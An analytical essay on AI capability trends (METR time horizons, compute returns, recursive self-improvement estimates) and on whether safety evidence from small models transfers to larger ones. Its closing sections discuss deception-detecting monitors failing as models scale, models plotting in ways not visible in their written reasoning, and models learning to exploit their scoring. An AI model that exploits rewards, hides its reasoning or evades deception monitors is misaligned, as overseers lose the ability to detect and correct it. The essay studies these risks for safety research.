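METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which is only loosely related to the number of steps. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work a task requires. Its success rate would then have a half-life, and doubling a task's length would square the agent's chance of success. The longest tasks it can complete 80 per cent of the time should be about a third as long as those it can complete 50 per cent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured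 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

People did much better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50 per cent at an hour and a half and still above 20 per cent at 12 hours. Ord gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25 per cent, but his own rule of squaring the success rate each time the task length doubles gives 0.4 per cent, so the gap is larger than he thought. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. The average also mixes people of different ability, which would produce a similar pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

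More recent analysis counts against a constant failure rate for AI too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, whereas difficulty rose steadily outside that range. If the failure rate were constant, a system that succeeded on 90 per cent of the 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21 per cent of the 30-minute ones. Fithian also concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Underlying improvement can therefore speed up or slow down considerably while the trend in minutes remains steadily exponential.

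METR first estimated that task length doubled every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

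The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But an error in those task times as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

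METR's next major update, in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, but models were weaker on work that required judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Growth in the length of one kind of task therefore doesn't show that quality is growing equally fast on all kinds.

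Pretraining compute alone probably can't account for the trend. With Hoffmann's scaling-law constants and the best split between parameters and data, reducible loss falls as compute^−0.15. If errors per step fell at the same rate, compute that grew 4.5-fold a year would double task length only every three years. Doubling task length every seven months needs an exponent γ of about 0.8. Growing it tenfold a year needs about 1.5, which would mean length grew faster than compute. So either errors on these tasks fall much faster than loss does, or better methods and data explain much of the growth. Reinforcement learning has contributed so much since 2024 that better methods must be a large part of the explanation.

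### The cost of each gain

When returns are sub-linear, steady progress requires inputs that keep multiplying. The table shows the effect on task length at three values of γ.

| γ | Compute needed for twice the length | Doubling time if compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Doubling time if it grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times as much | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 11 months | 3.4 years |
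| 0.15 | about 100 times | 3.1 years | 11 years |

The last two columns use the same curve relating length to compute. Progress slows because compute grows more slowly, so someone looking only at dates might wrongly conclude that the method had stopped working.

Compute can't keep growing at the faster rate through spending alone. If a training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $59 trillion after ten years, about half of what the world produces in a year. Cheaper chips and more efficient methods can postpone the slowdown because they increase the effective compute that each dollar buys.

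Toby Ord argued in an essay of early 2025 that scaling compute gives very poor returns. In the scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, loss falls roughly as compute^−0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Ord argued that AI improved quickly because companies increased their resources by enormous factors. He later added that METR's graphs leave out the cost of running the agents, which may also be rising exponentially. This would limit the usefulness of an agent that can do a day's work if it costs more than the person it replaces.

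A reply to the first point is that nobody needs to halve the loss, since small reductions have accompanied large gains in ability. Sinha and colleagues use the arithmetic of long tasks to make the same case for continued investment. A reply to the point about running costs is that they tend to fall quickly once a capability exists. Zhu estimates, for example, that the price of AI services at constant quality roughly halved in a year.

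These replies show that expensive progress may still be worth buying, but they don't refute Ord's claim that it is expensive. Paying four times as much to double task length is a good investment for a company if the longer tasks are worth more than four times as much to its customers, but scaling laws don't measure that value.

Higher reliability takes more time and compute. On Ord's half-life model, a user who needs 99 per cent reliability instead of 50 can give the agent tasks only one-seventieth as long, and each additional nine (99.9 per cent, then 99.99) divides the length by ten. Making up a factor of ten takes almost two years at the old rate, when task length doubled every seven months, and a hundred times the compute if γ = 0.5.

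### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

AI could offset rising costs by helping to invent better methods. Whether progress then accelerates depends mainly on how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, a number economists' models often call *r*. Software efficiency is how much a developer can do with a fixed amount of compute.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A is efficiency and R is the research effort so far, then

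A ∝ R^r, and R grows at a rate proportional to A

From this it follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times |

If r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last, whereas above 1 each takes less time. If r stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years, so something outside the model would have to stop the process before then.

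Sub-linear returns to compute do not determine r, which describes how much methods improve when researchers do more work. Returns to compute describe how much a model improves when developers give the same method more compute. A company can also use an efficiency gain to run more copies of a model instead of training a better one, and the number of copies grows in direct proportion to efficiency. Copies also have diminishing returns, since many researchers working at once will duplicate one another's efforts, but that effect has to be measured separately.

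In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the problem to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each split atom splits slightly less than one other on average, and grows if it splits slightly more. He used human evolution as evidence that returns need not fall sharply. Natural selection made human brains several times larger than those of our ape-like ancestors without any sign that further gains in ability were becoming much harder. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because culture developed along with the brain and nobody can separate their effects.

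The philosopher David Thorstad argues the opposite in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He holds that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of the research process can hold back the rest, and that intelligence grows sub-linearly with the resources used to produce it. For the last claim, he cites fields such as computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

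What the chess example shows depends on how strength is measured. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains points at a steady rate, its rating grows linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially. Thorstad's claim is true of the rating, but the rating alone can't show that improvement is slowing in a way that would prevent acceleration.

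His point about ideas has better support, but it isn't conclusive either. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is about 4 doublings of effort. Over the same four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about 5 doublings of density. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Chip researchers also had better computers and more expensive factories, so their effort explains only part of the gain.

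Estimates for software are closer to the threshold. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually complete records. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central estimate of 1.2. This range includes both slowing and accelerating progress, so nobody knows r precisely enough to decide between Yudkowsky and Thorstad.

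The simple model also leaves out experiments. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and with a fixed number of chips, a larger team of AI researchers would have less compute each. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is fairly strong here. If a tenth of the research process can't go any faster, even infinitely fast work on the rest would make the whole process at most ten times faster.

Forethought points out that methods whose benefit grows with scale make forecasts more uncertain in both directions. If past progress relied on growing compute, researchers with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than that progress suggests. But each increase in compute may also let researchers find methods whose benefits were too small to notice in smaller experiments. AI-driven research might therefore find far more improvements if it began when training runs used 10^32 operations than if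 it began at 10^27.

One proposed treaty to restrain AI would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought argues that if most improvements work only at large scale, the cap would be more effective by itself than the treaty's drafters thought. By the same reasoning, governments that let training runs grow would struggle to hold back better methods, because larger experiments would make the improvements obvious.

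### The first measurements of acceleration

There is now direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though it doesn't give a value for r. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

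The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The pace is also measured on an index of capabilities, where equal steps may not be equally hard.

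Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI roughly doubles the earlier pace. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

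That condition is uncertain. When AI first becomes useful in research, it adds so much labour to what people already do that the pace of progress can double even if r is below 1. In that case, the pace would keep rising while companies handed more of the work to AI, then begin to fall once AI was doing nearly all of it. A single measurement of a faster pace couldn't distinguish this from a true runaway. Repeated measurements would help, especially with records of how much research effort and experimental compute went into each gain.

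### Does safety evidence carry over to larger models?

Developers often study safety in small models, which are cheaper to train and less dangerous. Whether the results apply to larger models depends on why the small ones were safe.

If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, small gains in its accuracy on each step of a long task can make it dangerous, even if it learns no new algorithm. Suppose a cyberattack takes 500 steps and any error ruins it. A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step succeeds 0.7 per cent of the time, while one with 99.9 per cent succeeds 61 per cent of the time. Because this danger can come from more of the same improvement, developers can anticipate it by measuring accuracy on single steps.

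Other safety evidence depends on how a model works. Suppose researchers build a monitor that detects deception from a small model's internal activity. If a larger model runs the same learned algorithm more reliably, the monitor should keep working with modest adjustments. The Pythia models used much the same steps for simple grammatical tasks at most sizes, which is encouraging for tasks of that kind. If the algorithm changes at some size, the monitor may fail there, and average loss may not reveal the change. For example, the order of the names strongly influences the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's answers when it compares countries, and someone who studied that model would have wrongly expected the same of the 13-billion-parameter model. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on an incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly as models grow.

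Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* took the strongest position. He accepted the evidence that the language models of 2023 did not secretly plot against their developers. But he thought they were safe because they could not search for actions that would achieve their goals, which was also why they were not generally intelligent. In his view, any change that gave them general intelligence would also remove that safety. He compared studying language models to make AGI safe with studying gorilla brains to win arguments with humans about moral philosophy.

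He worried mainly that developers would not notice the change. He imagined a researcher who correctly concludes that current systems are safe, then finds a small modification that removes one of their limitations. The modification also removes a property that the safety argument relied on, but the researcher still thinks of the system as an ordinary language model and never revisits the conclusion.

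Part of this scenario has happened. After 2023, developers added large-scale reinforcement learning to language models. People still call the results language models, although they plan and act over long periods in ways earlier ones could not. Conclusions from 2023 about what such models would never do needed to be re-examined. This supports Ruthenis's warning about relying on old conclusions, but not his claim that the new systems must have the dangerous motives he described.

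Several commenters objected that "nearly no data" was too strong. One agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is little evidence about more powerful systems, but thought that careful experiments on current models could provide much more. For example, researchers can train a model to have a dangerous property and test whether their methods detect or remove it. Another commenter objected to the sharp division between AGI and everything else. He asked readers to imagine that people feared an invasion by intelligent aliens, and that scientists captured an animal from the aliens' planet that was as clever as a chimpanzee and taught it to be helpful and harmless. He thought this would be real, if incomplete, evidence about how hard the aliens would be to deal with.

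Ruthenis replied with an analogy in which a tribe adopts a puppy from a nearby city. The puppy's loyalty does not show that the city's rulers have no plans to destroy the tribe. The analogy works only if AGI will be as different from current models as the rulers are from the puppy, which is the point in dispute. If AGI and current models come from similar training on similar data, a current model is better evidence about AGI than the puppy is about the rulers.

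Another objection was that a language model might become very capable while each pass through its layers remained weak. It would then have to do any complicated plotting in writing, where people could read it. The commenter who raised this thought it about 15 per cent likely that AI could automate research under this restriction, and another put the chance much higher. The limits on what a transformer can compute before it writes something down give the idea some support. But the written reasoning must also accurately reflect what the model is doing, and Ruthenis's defenders doubted that developers were on course to ensure that.

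When challenged, Ruthenis conceded that his title might have been inaccurate, though he mostly stood by it. He restated his main claim more modestly, saying that the algorithms current models run do not necessarily include everything important about how an AGI would think. He also accepted that current training provides some evidence about how rewards and gradient descent shape a system.

That concession separates two kinds of evidence that the phrase "nearly no data" lumps together. Some findings are about the learning algorithm, such as the finding that rewarding a model for high scores teaches it to exploit the scoring. These can apply to much larger models if developers train them in a similar way. A finding about a learned algorithm, such as where a model represents deception, applies only while larger models keep that algorithm. Before relying on such a finding, developers can plant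 a known fault in a copy of the larger model and test whether the monitor built on the smaller one still finds it.
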